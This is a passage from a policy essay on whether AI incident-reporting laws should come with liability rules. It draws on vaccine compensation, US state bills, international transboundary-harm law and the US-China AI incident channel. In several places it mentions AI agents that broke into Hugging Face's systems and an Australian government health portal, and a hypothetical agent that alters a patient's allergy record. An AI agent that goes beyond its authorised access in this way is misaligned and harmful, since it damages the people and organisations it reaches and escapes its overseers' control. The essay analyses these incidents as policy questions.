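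A claimant who rejects the result can sue the manufacturer. Under *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), she cannot argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine, but she can still argue that it made a faulty batch or gave doctors inadequate warnings.

Doctors must record the manufacturer and batch number of each vaccine and report listed injuries to the government, but they do not have to decide whether the vaccine caused them. Their reports go into a public database, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). In 1999, 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants led health officials to suspend use of RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it three months later, and the government eventually added the injury to the table.

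The vaccine scheme is the most complete answer to the conflict between reporting and liability, because a doctor can report an injury without exposing anyone to much liability, and the victim can still get paid. It would be difficult to reproduce for frontier AI. Officials test vaccines before doctors can use them, and each vaccine has a limited number of plausible side effects. A table of injuries would be hard to write for AI agents, which are general enough to overwrite a hospital's files one day and break into a company's servers the next.

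A table might be possible for a narrower group of products. For agents that manage medical records, it could include a presumption that the agent was responsible if it changed a patient's allergy field and she then received a drug she was allergic to. Incident reports would help officials decide what to list. The patient would still need enough of the logs to show that the change happened, but not the vendor's test results or internal messages.

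The vaccine tax also gives manufacturers little reason to make a vaccine safer, because it does not rise with the injuries a particular product causes. An AI fund could charge careless developers more, but officials would have to decide which ones were careless, and so answer some of the questions about fault that a no-fault fund is supposed to avoid.

### Removing liability

A later law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, protects companies that supply vaccines, drugs and other medical products in a declared health emergency, as well as the people who administer them. People can sue only over a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they need unusually strong evidence.

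The act has its own compensation programme, but it is much less generous than the one for childhood vaccines. People normally have one year from receiving the product to apply, and they cannot ask a court to review the decision. By mid-2024, people had filed more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products, and the programme had compensated well under 1% of them.

Vaccinators still had to report serious injuries to VAERS despite the PREP Act's immunity, and the reports helped officials identify a rare heart inflammation in young men in 2021. This shows that reporting can help identify dangers even when companies face almost no liability, although the injured mostly had to cover their own losses.

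Congress took a narrower approach to computer security in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that monitor their own systems for attacks and share what they find. Without the law, some of this monitoring could violate wiretapping and surveillance rules, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. Congress extended the law in September 2026, but it was due to lapse in early December, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

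This immunity covers only claims over the sharing itself. After the July breach, Hugging Face could have sent other companies the addresses and methods the agents had used, and nobody could have sued it for doing so. If the breach had exposed customers' private data, those customers could still have sued over the security flaws that let the agents in. Such a law deals with only part of the conflict, because it protects a warning about an attacker better than a company's account of its own mistakes.

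### The federal advice of November 2026

GovAI points out that the public learned about the recent AI incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and the developers themselves. Most developers could have disclosed less. GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. This seems sensible because no one knows much about what would persuade AI developers to come forward. A pilot could show whether protected companies report sooner and reveal more than others.

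The Super Intelligence Force has also moved toward limiting liability, without waiting for a pilot. In October, it told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face consequences. At a White House meeting on 12 November, its officials advised agencies to relax their policies on liability for cybersecurity incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays Bloomberg's account, which came from an unnamed administration official. The official said that existing standards for regulatory action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information, and that agencies should limit liability for the next 12 months, perhaps longer.

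Accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News describes the advice as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. But Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged agencies not to take action against companies that suffer attacks because AI overwhelmed their defences. That describes victims such as Hugging Face, not the developer whose agents carried out the attack. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* also emphasises potential victims, reporting that officials discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could reveal attacks and weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences".

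Precautions that were reasonable for a bank a year ago may not stop an AI agent today, and fining the bank might only discourage it from reporting an attack. A developer has far more control over whether its own agents attack anyone. If agencies also stopped acting against developers, they would give up penalties in the cases where penalties are most likely to prevent harm.

It is also unclear what a company would have to do in return. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page, describes relief for AI companies that report critical incidents voluntarily. The other accounts present the relief as a way to encourage reporting, but do not mention a deadline, a required level of detail or a duty to fix the problem. A company could perhaps benefit by reporting only what it would have disclosed anyway.

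None of these accounts mentions private lawsuits, and advice of this kind would not stop them. An agency can decide not to seek a fine, but it normally cannot waive someone else's claim. The injured patient could still sue for negligence under state law, and California's attorney general could continue his case against OpenAI. The underlying facts would be as available as before.

The advice could still affect private claims indirectly. Geller quotes the view that the "cybersecurity risk environment has changed" for organisations that recently had reasonable protections. If a customer sues a company after a breach, the company could cite this view as evidence that its precautions were reasonable, though a judge would not have to agree. The customer might also lose potential evidence, because an agency that does not investigate will not uncover documents that she could use.

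The Federal Trade Commission may have the hardest choice. According to Shorouk News, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson belongs to the task force and attended the meeting, weeks after his agency had prepared for possible legal action against AI companies over the safety of their products. The task force can advise agencies to hold back, but each agency must decide how to handle its own cases.

Private claims matter more if agencies do hold back. At a conference in New York in early December, business leaders disagreed about who should pay when AI tools contribute to a cyberattack, according to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026). A victim could sue the company that built the agent, the company that deployed it, the company that was breached, or all three. Steve Cahillane, the chief executive of Kraft Heinz, wanted developers to take much more responsibility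 but was unsure who should pay. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's infrastructure, compared the question to whether computer makers should be liable when someone uses their machines to cause harm.

Vahdat's comparison works when a criminal uses a model as a tool. It is less convincing for the Hugging Face breach, because the developer was running the agents itself.

Limiting private claims would take legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, opposes a proposal by several senators to limit both liability and state enforcement against major technology companies. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, EPIC argues that the rapid spread of AI systems makes this a particularly bad time for such limits.

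### Protection for certified developers

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, would give developers liability protection for meeting safety standards rather than for reporting incidents. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that governments license private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

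The private body would audit each developer every year and could withdraw its certificate. The government would supervise the private bodies and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. A developer would also lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Under Ball's plan, specialists could update technical standards faster than legislators or courts, and developers would know in advance what they had to do. But the private bodies would compete for customers, and a developer might prefer the certifier with the less demanding review. The government might find it hard to tell a lenient certifier from an efficient one before something went wrong.

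If the certificate covers a misuse, the victim could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be impossible to find or have no money. Ball does not propose a fund to cover damages the victim cannot recover. The victim could also find it harder to get the developer's records, because the developer would no longer be a defendant unless the victim could argue that one of the exceptions applied.

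The injured patient would fare better because she could still sue the developer. Ball's immunity would not apply, since nobody misused the agent in the hospital's case.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, used a similar idea. In the version that senators considered that spring, the attorney general would approve private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. A certificate would help a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury and property damage, including claims that did not involve misuse.

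How much such a law would hurt the patient depends on the form of the defence. If certification were a complete defence, she could lose her case even if she proved that the developer had been careless. If it created only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, she could still win with that proof. She would then have a greater need for the developer's test results and internal warnings, so the presumption would be fair only if the law also gave her access to them. The certifier's audit files would be an obvious first source.

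### Illinois's SB 3444

The most far-reaching state proposal was Illinois's SB 3444 in 2026. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its models if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and a transparency report.

The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone using the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something on its own that would be a crime if a human did it.

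SB 3444 would therefore have protected developers only against claims for the worst disasters. The injured patient could still have sued, because one injury is far below the threshold. If an agent attacked hospitals on its own and seriously injured 99 people, each with a loss of $2 million, a developer that had been negligent but not reckless could owe them $198 million. The developer would owe nothing if the agent seriously injured one more person.

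This would weaken the incentive to take care where it is already weakest. In the earlier numerical example, a 70% chance of a successful claim made the $6 million precaution worth taking. If the harm met the bill's definition, a developer that satisfied both conditions would save nothing in damages by taking the same precaution. Liability would still discourage recklessness but not ordinary carelessness.

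The developer would not have had to report the incident. The publication condition concerned documents about a company's models in general, which the company could publish without revealing what had gone wrong in a particular case. The bill therefore gave developers no new reason to be candid after a disaster.

OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that its approach focused on reducing the most serious risks while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. It also wanted to avoid rules that differ from state to state. The company's leaders have since called for a stronger reporting law in California. These positions are compatible, because a developer can want both more reporting and less liability.

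Anthropic opposed the bill, arguing that a transparency law should make companies accountable and not excuse them from liability. Its disagreement with OpenAI is useful evidence about what developers need, because Anthropic faces similar risks and would have received the same immunity, but evidently did not consider immunity a necessary condition for transparency.

The bill's supporters could argue that fear of unlimited claims might keep useful models off the market, and that no company can pay for a catastrophe of this size anyway. The second point is true of many companies and many disasters. But a developer that could pay only $20 billion of a $100 billion loss would still pay the victims $20 billion, and the prospect of losing that money would give it a reason to be careful.

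A legislature can limit liability without leaving victims to bear the loss, as Congress did for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act capped the damages that the industry would owe after a reactor accident but required operators to arrange the money in advance. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, which brings the total to more than $16 billion. Because they share this cost, operators also have a reason to watch one another's safety.

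SB 3444 did not require insurance or set up a fund. After a disaster that met the bill's definition, victims could have sued a vendor or hospital that had used the model, but few of these could have paid for 100 deaths. Victims could also have sued a terrorist who had used it, probably with even less success. The rest of the cost would have fallen on the victims, their own insurers and taxpayers.

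The victims would also have found it hard to prove recklessness. The published safety protocol would show only what the developer had promised to do. Evidence that staff had seen a warning and let the agent continue would be in internal messages. The bill did not make the developer's other records secret, but claimants can rarely obtain such messages at the start of a lawsuit.

Illinois enacted SB 315, its reporting and audit law, instead.

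## Notification and consultation between states

Like American legislators, governments have found it easier to agree with one another on warnings than on who should pay. International law has dealt with this problem for about fifty years, mostly in cases of pollution, nuclear accidents and falling satellites.

### The International Law Commission

The International Law Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts that drafts rules for governments to consider. In 1978, it began work on liability for harm from activities that international law does not prohibit. For example, a country might run a nuclear power station lawfully and carefully but still contaminate its neighbour. The usual rules on state responsibility do not cover such a case because they apply only when a state has done something wrong.

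*Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) describes the 28 years of work on the articles, the last nine of which Pemmaraju led. The first person in charge, Robert Quentin-Baxter, proposed that states should have to inform and cooperate with countries they put at risk, but failing to take one of these steps would not in itself have given the other country a claim. His successor, Julio Barbosa, wanted to delete that limit on claims, though he would still have allowed a claim only if the failure had led to harm.

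Liability was harder to agree on. Barbosa first wanted the state where the activity took place to pay, even if it had been careful. Critics objected that the activity was lawful. Barbosa then proposed that the operator pay regardless of fault, and the state only if it had failed to take care.

Developing countries were still worried, partly because of the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from an Indian plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people. A government may know much less about such a plant than the multinational that runs it. Barbosa suggested presuming that the government knew or could have known the risks unless evidence showed otherwise, but this did not reassure the developing countries. Governments that host AI developers could make the same objection today.

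In 1997, the commission split the topic in two, giving priority to preventing harm and postponing any decision on who should bear the loss. Most governments wanted it to finish the work on liability, according to Pemmaraju, while a few, including Japan and the United Kingdom, preferred to drop it.

The commission adopted 19 articles on prevention in 2001. They cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another country through their physical consequences. Before authorising such an activity, a state must have the risk assessed. If the assessment shows such a risk, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their response. It must consult them if they ask, but it does not need their consent. If they can't agree, it may go ahead, as long as it takes their interests into account. In an emergency, it must warn them without delay.

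These articles would fit AI awkwardly. An agent that causes a patient to receive the wrong drug has physical consequences, but one that copies a private code repository arguably does not. The articles also let states withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, and governments might say that most of what they know about frontier models falls into these categories.

The UN General Assembly's *Principles on the allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), which the commission finished that year, accept that accidents can happen even when a state has met all its duties of prevention. One of their two purposes is "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims, according to the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006). The principles recommend that operators be liable without proof of fault and carry insurance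 or other financial security. If the insurance or security is not enough, the state should make sure more money is available.

The principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs. That was plainly OpenAI in the Hugging Face breach, but in the hospital case, the hospital, the vendor and the developer could each say that one of the others was in command.

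Neither the 2001 articles nor the principles became a treaty. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no UN treaty based on the articles, and the General Assembly has since discussed them several times without opening negotiations. The principles are only recommendations. In its commentary, the Commission describes them as general and residual, meaning that they fill gaps left by more specific rules.

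The split is hard to blame for this. Before it, the commission spent 19 years on a single topic without agreeing on liability, and it finished the principles nine years after the split. Postponing liability probably helped the commission produce a text, but it did not make governments more willing to be bound by one.

### Four treaties in different orders

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 kilometres away detected the fallout, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. By 26 September, governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it took effect a month later. A state must now tell countries that may be affected when and where an accident happened, and send them data about the radioactive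 release.

The convention does not cover compensation. Treaties on nuclear liability already existed, but the Soviet Union had not joined them. No government brought a formal claim against it, and several paid their own farmers for contaminated produce. States linked the two main liability treaties in 1988. In 1997 they agreed to raise the minimum liability under one of them to roughly $400 million, but the increase took effect only in 2003, 17 years after the accident.

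In 1992, European governments adopted a convention on industrial accidents that requires them to warn one another and to support work on liability rules. In January 2000, before the convention took effect, a dam at a Romanian gold-processing plant failed and released about 100,000 cubic metres of water contaminated with cyanide. The water flowed into Hungary and killed a huge number of fish. Romania's warnings gave Hungarian officials time to protect water supplies, and UN investigators later concluded that the exchange of information had reduced the damage.

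The spill led governments to negotiate a liability protocol, which they adopted in 2003. It would make operators pay for harm that reaches another country through shared rivers and lakes, even if they were not at fault. The protocol needs 16 ratifications to take effect, and only Hungary has ratified it. Upstream countries have less reason to join because their companies are more likely to have to pay.

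The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers the movement of living genetically modified organisms between countries. Its negotiators could not agree on liability rules either, but they required members to start work on them at their first meeting and try to finish within four years.

The negotiations started in February 2004. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of relevant documents from the work of the International Law Commission* (2006) records that the secretariat circulated the Commission's texts, including its draft principles on loss, to the negotiators for a meeting in Montreal two years later. The members adopted a supplementary protocol in October 2010, more than two years after their deadline, and it took effect in March 2018.

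The supplementary protocol mainly requires governments to make operators prevent or repair damage to biodiversity. An authority can do the repairs itself and recover the cost. But a farmer who loses income because modified seeds have contaminated his crop must usually rely on his own country's law. The negotiators kept working because of the timetable, but they did not agree on a common rule for private claims.

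Space law went in the opposite order. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if the state took every precaution. In January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell out of orbit and scattered debris from its nuclear reactor across northern Canada. The search and clean-up cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6 million of this, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without accepting liability.

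Canada's claim could be challenged because the convention covers injury and damage to property, and most of the debris fell on empty land. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made the land unfit for use. The hospital would have to argue something similar about its corrupted files. Canada also complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it before the satellite came down. The General Assembly adopted principles calling for such warnings only in 1992, and they apply when a satellite with a nuclear power source malfunctions.

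| Subject | Duty to warn other states | Liability rule | Status of the liability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | 1986 | Treaties from the 1960s; reforms in 1988 and 1997 | In force, but many countries have not joined |
| Industrial accidents | 1992 | 2003 | Not in force |
| Modified organisms | 2000 | 2010 | In force since 2018; private claims mostly left to national law |
| Nuclear-powered satellites | 1992, as non-binding principles | 1972 | In force since 1972 |

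Four cases are too few to show whether warning duties speed up liability rules or hold them back. Who would have to pay seems to have mattered more than whether warning duties came first. In 1972, only a few governments could launch satellites, they expected accidents on the ground to be rare, and it was usually possible to tell whose satellite had fallen. The 2003 protocol would have imposed costs on many private companies in countries that gained little from it.

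Frontier AI has something in common with both. Few companies can train the most capable models, which might make a liability treaty easier to negotiate. But an AI agent can be much harder to trace than a satellite, as Hugging Face found.

### What a broken duty to consult is worth

A dispute between Argentina and Uruguay shows what a country can expect when its neighbour breaks only a procedural duty. The River Uruguay forms part of their border. Under a 1975 treaty, a country planning major works there must first inform a joint commission, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage. If so, the other country must receive the technical details and then has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two countries have another 180 days to negotiate.

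Uruguay authorised two pulp mills, one in October 2003 and the other in February 2005, without informing the commission first. It sent Argentina the environmental assessments only afterwards. The company behind the first mill decided not to build on the river. The second company, the Finnish-owned Botnia, opened its mill in November 2007.

Argentina sued Uruguay in May 2006. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found by 13 votes to one that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate, and by 11 votes to three that it had not broken its duties to prevent pollution.

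Argentina wanted Uruguay to restore the situation that existed before the breach, which would have meant dismantling the mill. It also wanted compensation, including for losses in tourism and agriculture, and a guarantee that Uruguay would follow the treaty in future. It got only a declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongly.

Two findings led to this result. First, the breach had ended by 3 February 2006, when the negotiations failed and Uruguay became free to build at its own risk. Second, Argentina had not proved that the mill caused harm. On one day in January 2008, for example, the mill's discharge contained 13 milligrams of certain chlorine compounds per litre, more than double the limit of six, but the judges did not have convincing evidence that this was more than an isolated episode. Two of the dissenting judges thought the court should have appointed its own scientific experts.

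The mill had been running for more than two years when the court ruled. An Argentine campaign group complained that the verdict came "much too late", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Court finds fault with IFC-backed paper mill* (2010). Argentina had asked for a temporary order in 2006, but the judges refused because they did not think construction would create a fait accompli.

The court treated consultation and prevention as separate duties. According to the court's longer summary of the case, nothing in the treaty suggests that a country can meet its duty to prevent pollution just by following the procedure, or that failing to follow it automatically breaches that duty. The procedure therefore could not replace the rule on harm, and a breach of the procedure did not help Argentina prove harm.

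The weakness of this approach is that consultation is supposed to change the plan. If Uruguay had consulted in time, it might have chosen a different site or stricter limits, but nobody can know because it did not. A patient who blamed her injury on a missing incident report would also struggle to show that the report would have prevented it.

The court has taken the same approach since. In 2015, it found that Costa Rica should have assessed how a new road might affect Nicaragua, but again ordered no compensation because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. In a related case, Costa Rica did prove physical damage from channels that Nicaragua had dug on Costa Rican territory, and in 2018 the court ordered Nicaragua to pay about $379,000.

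### The channel between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "SI", for super intelligence. Both governments also promised talks on risks and benefits. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the talks were to take place by November.

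The announced wording does not define an incident, set a deadline or mention compensation. The convention that followed Chernobyl, by contrast, specifies what triggers a notice, what it must contain and who must receive it. Governments wrote that convention in five months, but the accident had just shown them the consequences of not having one.

Progress since September has been slow. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the United States and China were still setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be the closest the arrangement comes to consultation, but it would not oblige either side to discuss a particular model.

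Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

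In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says the governments would first have to learn about incidents themselves. He thinks each country needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on when to notify each other. The United States has no such federal system.

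The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The choice of trigger would matter if the invented hospital were in Shanghai and the agent's developer in California. The hospital gave the agent access to its files, so the agent did not break in, and Triolo's trigger might not apply. Chan's might, since the hospital cancelled a week of operations. For the Hugging Face breach, Triolo's trigger might apply and Chan's might not, because the agents clearly broke in but did fairly little damage.

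Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A quick warning could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. If an agent reached a system that controls nuclear weapons, she thinks both leaders should hear quickly. This is probably the best reason to have the channel, and it is unrelated to compensation.

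A channel between states fails if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Triolo thinks an AI channel could still be useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

Confidentiality would also limit the channel's value to victims. A message from Washington to Beijing would help the hospital in Shanghai only if Chinese officials passed it on. The nuclear convention allows governments to use what they receive freely unless the sender provided it in confidence. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule and list a few facts that a government must always pass on, such as which company's agent was involved.

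### An agent in an Australian government portal

The channel covers only two countries, and AI agents have already crossed other borders. VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

Few international rules cover an incident like this. Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which allows but does not require one government to send another information that might help an investigation. Australia's data-breach law can require the organisation that holds personal data to notify the people affected if serious harm is likely. In this case, the agency responsible for the data would have that duty, not OpenAI.

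Australia would also struggle to claim compensation from the United States. A state is generally not responsible for what a private company does unless, for example, the company acted under its direction or control. Australia could argue instead that the United States failed to take reasonable care to stop harm coming from its territory. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice accepted such a duty, which included monitoring private companies, but the court was applying a treaty about a shared river. The American government has said it does not see enough support among states for a general duty of this kind in cyberspace.

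Suing OpenAI would be simpler. Australia could bring a claim in its own courts, or perhaps in California, without the American government's help. It would still have to prove a loss that the law recognises, which could be difficult if the agent only read data.

### Companies are not states

The comparison with states is least convincing as an argument for putting procedural duties first. States negotiated over warnings partly because nobody could impose liability on them. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both countries have accepted its authority in some way, and a government that dislikes a liability treaty can stay out of it, as most did with the 2003 protocol. But if California's legislature makes developers liable, companies that do business there can't opt out, and its courts can make them pay.

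States also have reasons that companies lack for warning one another. A country that warns its neighbour about a spill may later need a warning from that neighbour. A hospital poses no comparable risk to an AI developer, so the developer has no such reason to warn it. A developer might warn other developers in the hope that they will do the same, but it has little reason to warn outsiders without a legal duty, or at least a reputation to protect.

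Consultation would be even harder to transfer. Uruguay had to authorise the mill before construction, which gave Argentina a clear moment to object, and everyone knew which country was downstream. The United States does not require developers to get permission to release a model, and the people whom a general-purpose agent might harm could live almost anywhere. A developer could consult a hospital that was about to use its agent, but not everyone whose website the agent might visit.

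The remedies differ too. A declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongly had some value for Argentina, because governments care about their standing with other governments and must keep dealing with each other. An injured patient needs money for her treatment and would get very little from a declaration that the vendor had notified her late.

In one respect, the patient might be worse off seeking compensation from a company than from a state, because the company may be unable to pay. The Soviet Union could afford to pay for the Cosmos clean-up once it had decided to settle. After the cyanide spill in Romania, the Australian company that part-owned the plant went into administration within weeks, so Hungary was unlikely to recover much from it. A law that let the patient sue the developer would not protect her against the developer's insolvency unless it also required the developer to carry insurance,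 as the 2006 principles recommend.

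## Whether reporting laws bring liability rules closer or put them off

California's legislature and governor could have made AI developers liable for harm, but they enacted a reporting law first. Supporters of starting with reporting expect the reports to help legislators write better liability rules later. Critics think a reporting law lets legislators put off deciding who pays for harm, and that some versions would take away legal claims victims already have.

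### The argument from lack of evidence

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a long defence of SB 53's approach by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who call the approach "trust but verify". Developers, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators can use the results to write later laws. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request.

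Singer and colleagues' argument about AI policy in general applies well to liability. Suppose California made developers strictly liable for everything their customers' agents did. If most failures turned out to start with the permissions customers grant, the rule would put pressure on the wrong companies. By then, vendors and insurers would have written their contracts around it and might resist a change. A few dozen detailed incident reports could show where such failures start and who could prevent them most cheaply.

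A reporting law is also easier to pass than a liability law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named disclosure, transparency and outside audits as measures that both large developers and safety advocates support. Legislators who insisted on liability from the start might fail to pass any law.

But while legislators wait to choose a new rule, victims can go uncompensated. In most American states, the hospital's patient gets nothing unless she can prove that someone was careless or that the agent was a defective product. More evidence also cannot settle whether a careful company should pay. And SB 53 does not require developers to report the facts that a debate about liability would need most: how much the victims lost, who paid for it, and whether the victims could tell whose model was responsible.

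Two contributors to the Carnegie report now work for AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the California report, is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the Carnegie report's advisory group, is at OpenAI. Both finished their work on the Carnegie report before they moved, according to its list of contributors. AI companies gain when legislators postpone liability, but that does not make the argument wrong.

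### The argument from delay

Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, argue the opposite. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked for an expert report, a move they compare to the "deny and delay playbook" that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used against legislation. The report came out in June 2025, more than halfway through the legislative year. By their account, it contained nothing substantial on liability, although Weil and Arnold had argued for liability in their comments on a draft. Stein and Harris expected little progress on liability until at least 2026. They also feared that legislators would expect Newsom to veto any new liability bill.

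A reporting law could delay liability rules even if nobody intended it to. After a well-publicised accident, legislators who had passed one could tell voters that they had already acted. Supporters of liability might also lose bargaining power. Large developers want one set of national rules instead of different rules in each state. If Congress gave them that in return for reporting alone, they would have less reason to accept liability later.

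New rules can also displace existing claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a patient's heart operation. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue the manufacturer under state tort law, because the FDA had approved the device and federal law barred states from adding their own requirements. Tort claims may be barred even when a statute includes a clause preserving them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal law provided that meeting a safety standard did not exempt a car maker from liability. The Court still rejected a driver's claim that her car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint.

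A reporting duty alone is unlikely to displace liability rules. It does not tell a company how to build its models, so a negligence claim would not conflict with it. The danger comes from the safety standards and preemption clauses that legislators may attach to it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 combined reporting with consequences for harm. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the bill would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and build a "kill switch" for their models, and would have clarified their legal liability. These developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a developer broke the rules and someone died or lost property as a result, the attorney general could have sued for damages. The final version did not let victims sue under it. Stein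 and Harris call the bill more modest than liability rules in other industries, because it covered only mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million.

Explaining his veto, Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" but did not think it was the best way to protect the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". His message called for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors, so he did not reject liability in principle.

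These reasons explain only part of what changed. SB 53 still selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, so his objection about size applies to it too. It left out the audits, the kill switch and the liability provisions. The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reports that his experts had focused more on transparency and reducing risks than on penalising companies. Industry lobbying is another likely explanation, but Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lobbied against SB 53 too, so the reporting law was not simply what the industry wanted.

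The reporting duty also became weaker. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted without a user's request or its controls critically failed, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. In most cases, SB 53 requires a report only after someone is hurt. The Hugging Face breach might therefore have been reportable under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the governor should have chosen the original, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

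Stein and Harris's prediction was only partly right. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed AB 316, which bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. He also signed SB 243, which lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break its safety rules. Neither law changes what the hospital's patient would have to prove about carelessness and causation. But they show that a legislature can pass a reporting law and still act on liability within weeks, at least on narrower questions.

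### The EU's AI Liability Directive

The EU planned to have both reporting duties and liability rules for AI. In September 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, the European Commission proposed two directives on liability. One became the revised Product Liability Directive. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had been careless, the court could in some cases have presumed that the carelessness caused what the AI system did.

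The AI Act was supposed to prepare for such claims, because claimants could have requested the logs and documents it requires. Five years after countries had to apply the proposed directive, the Commission would have reviewed whether the EU needed strict liability and compulsory insurance for some AI systems.

In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it did not foresee an agreement, and it did so later that year. Opponents thought that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, wanted to keep it and argued that large technology companies would benefit from its withdrawal.

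The withdrawal would matter to the hospital, which cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive but could have used the AI Liability Directive.

The EU case is a poor test of the argument from lack of evidence, because the Commission gave up on the AI Liability Directive before it had received any mandatory reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models. The duty to report those began in August 2025. The argument from delay fits somewhat better, since opponents of the directive could cite the AI Act as a reason not to go further. But they could also cite the Product Liability Directive, which is itself a liability rule.

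### Disclosures and liability bills in autumn 2026

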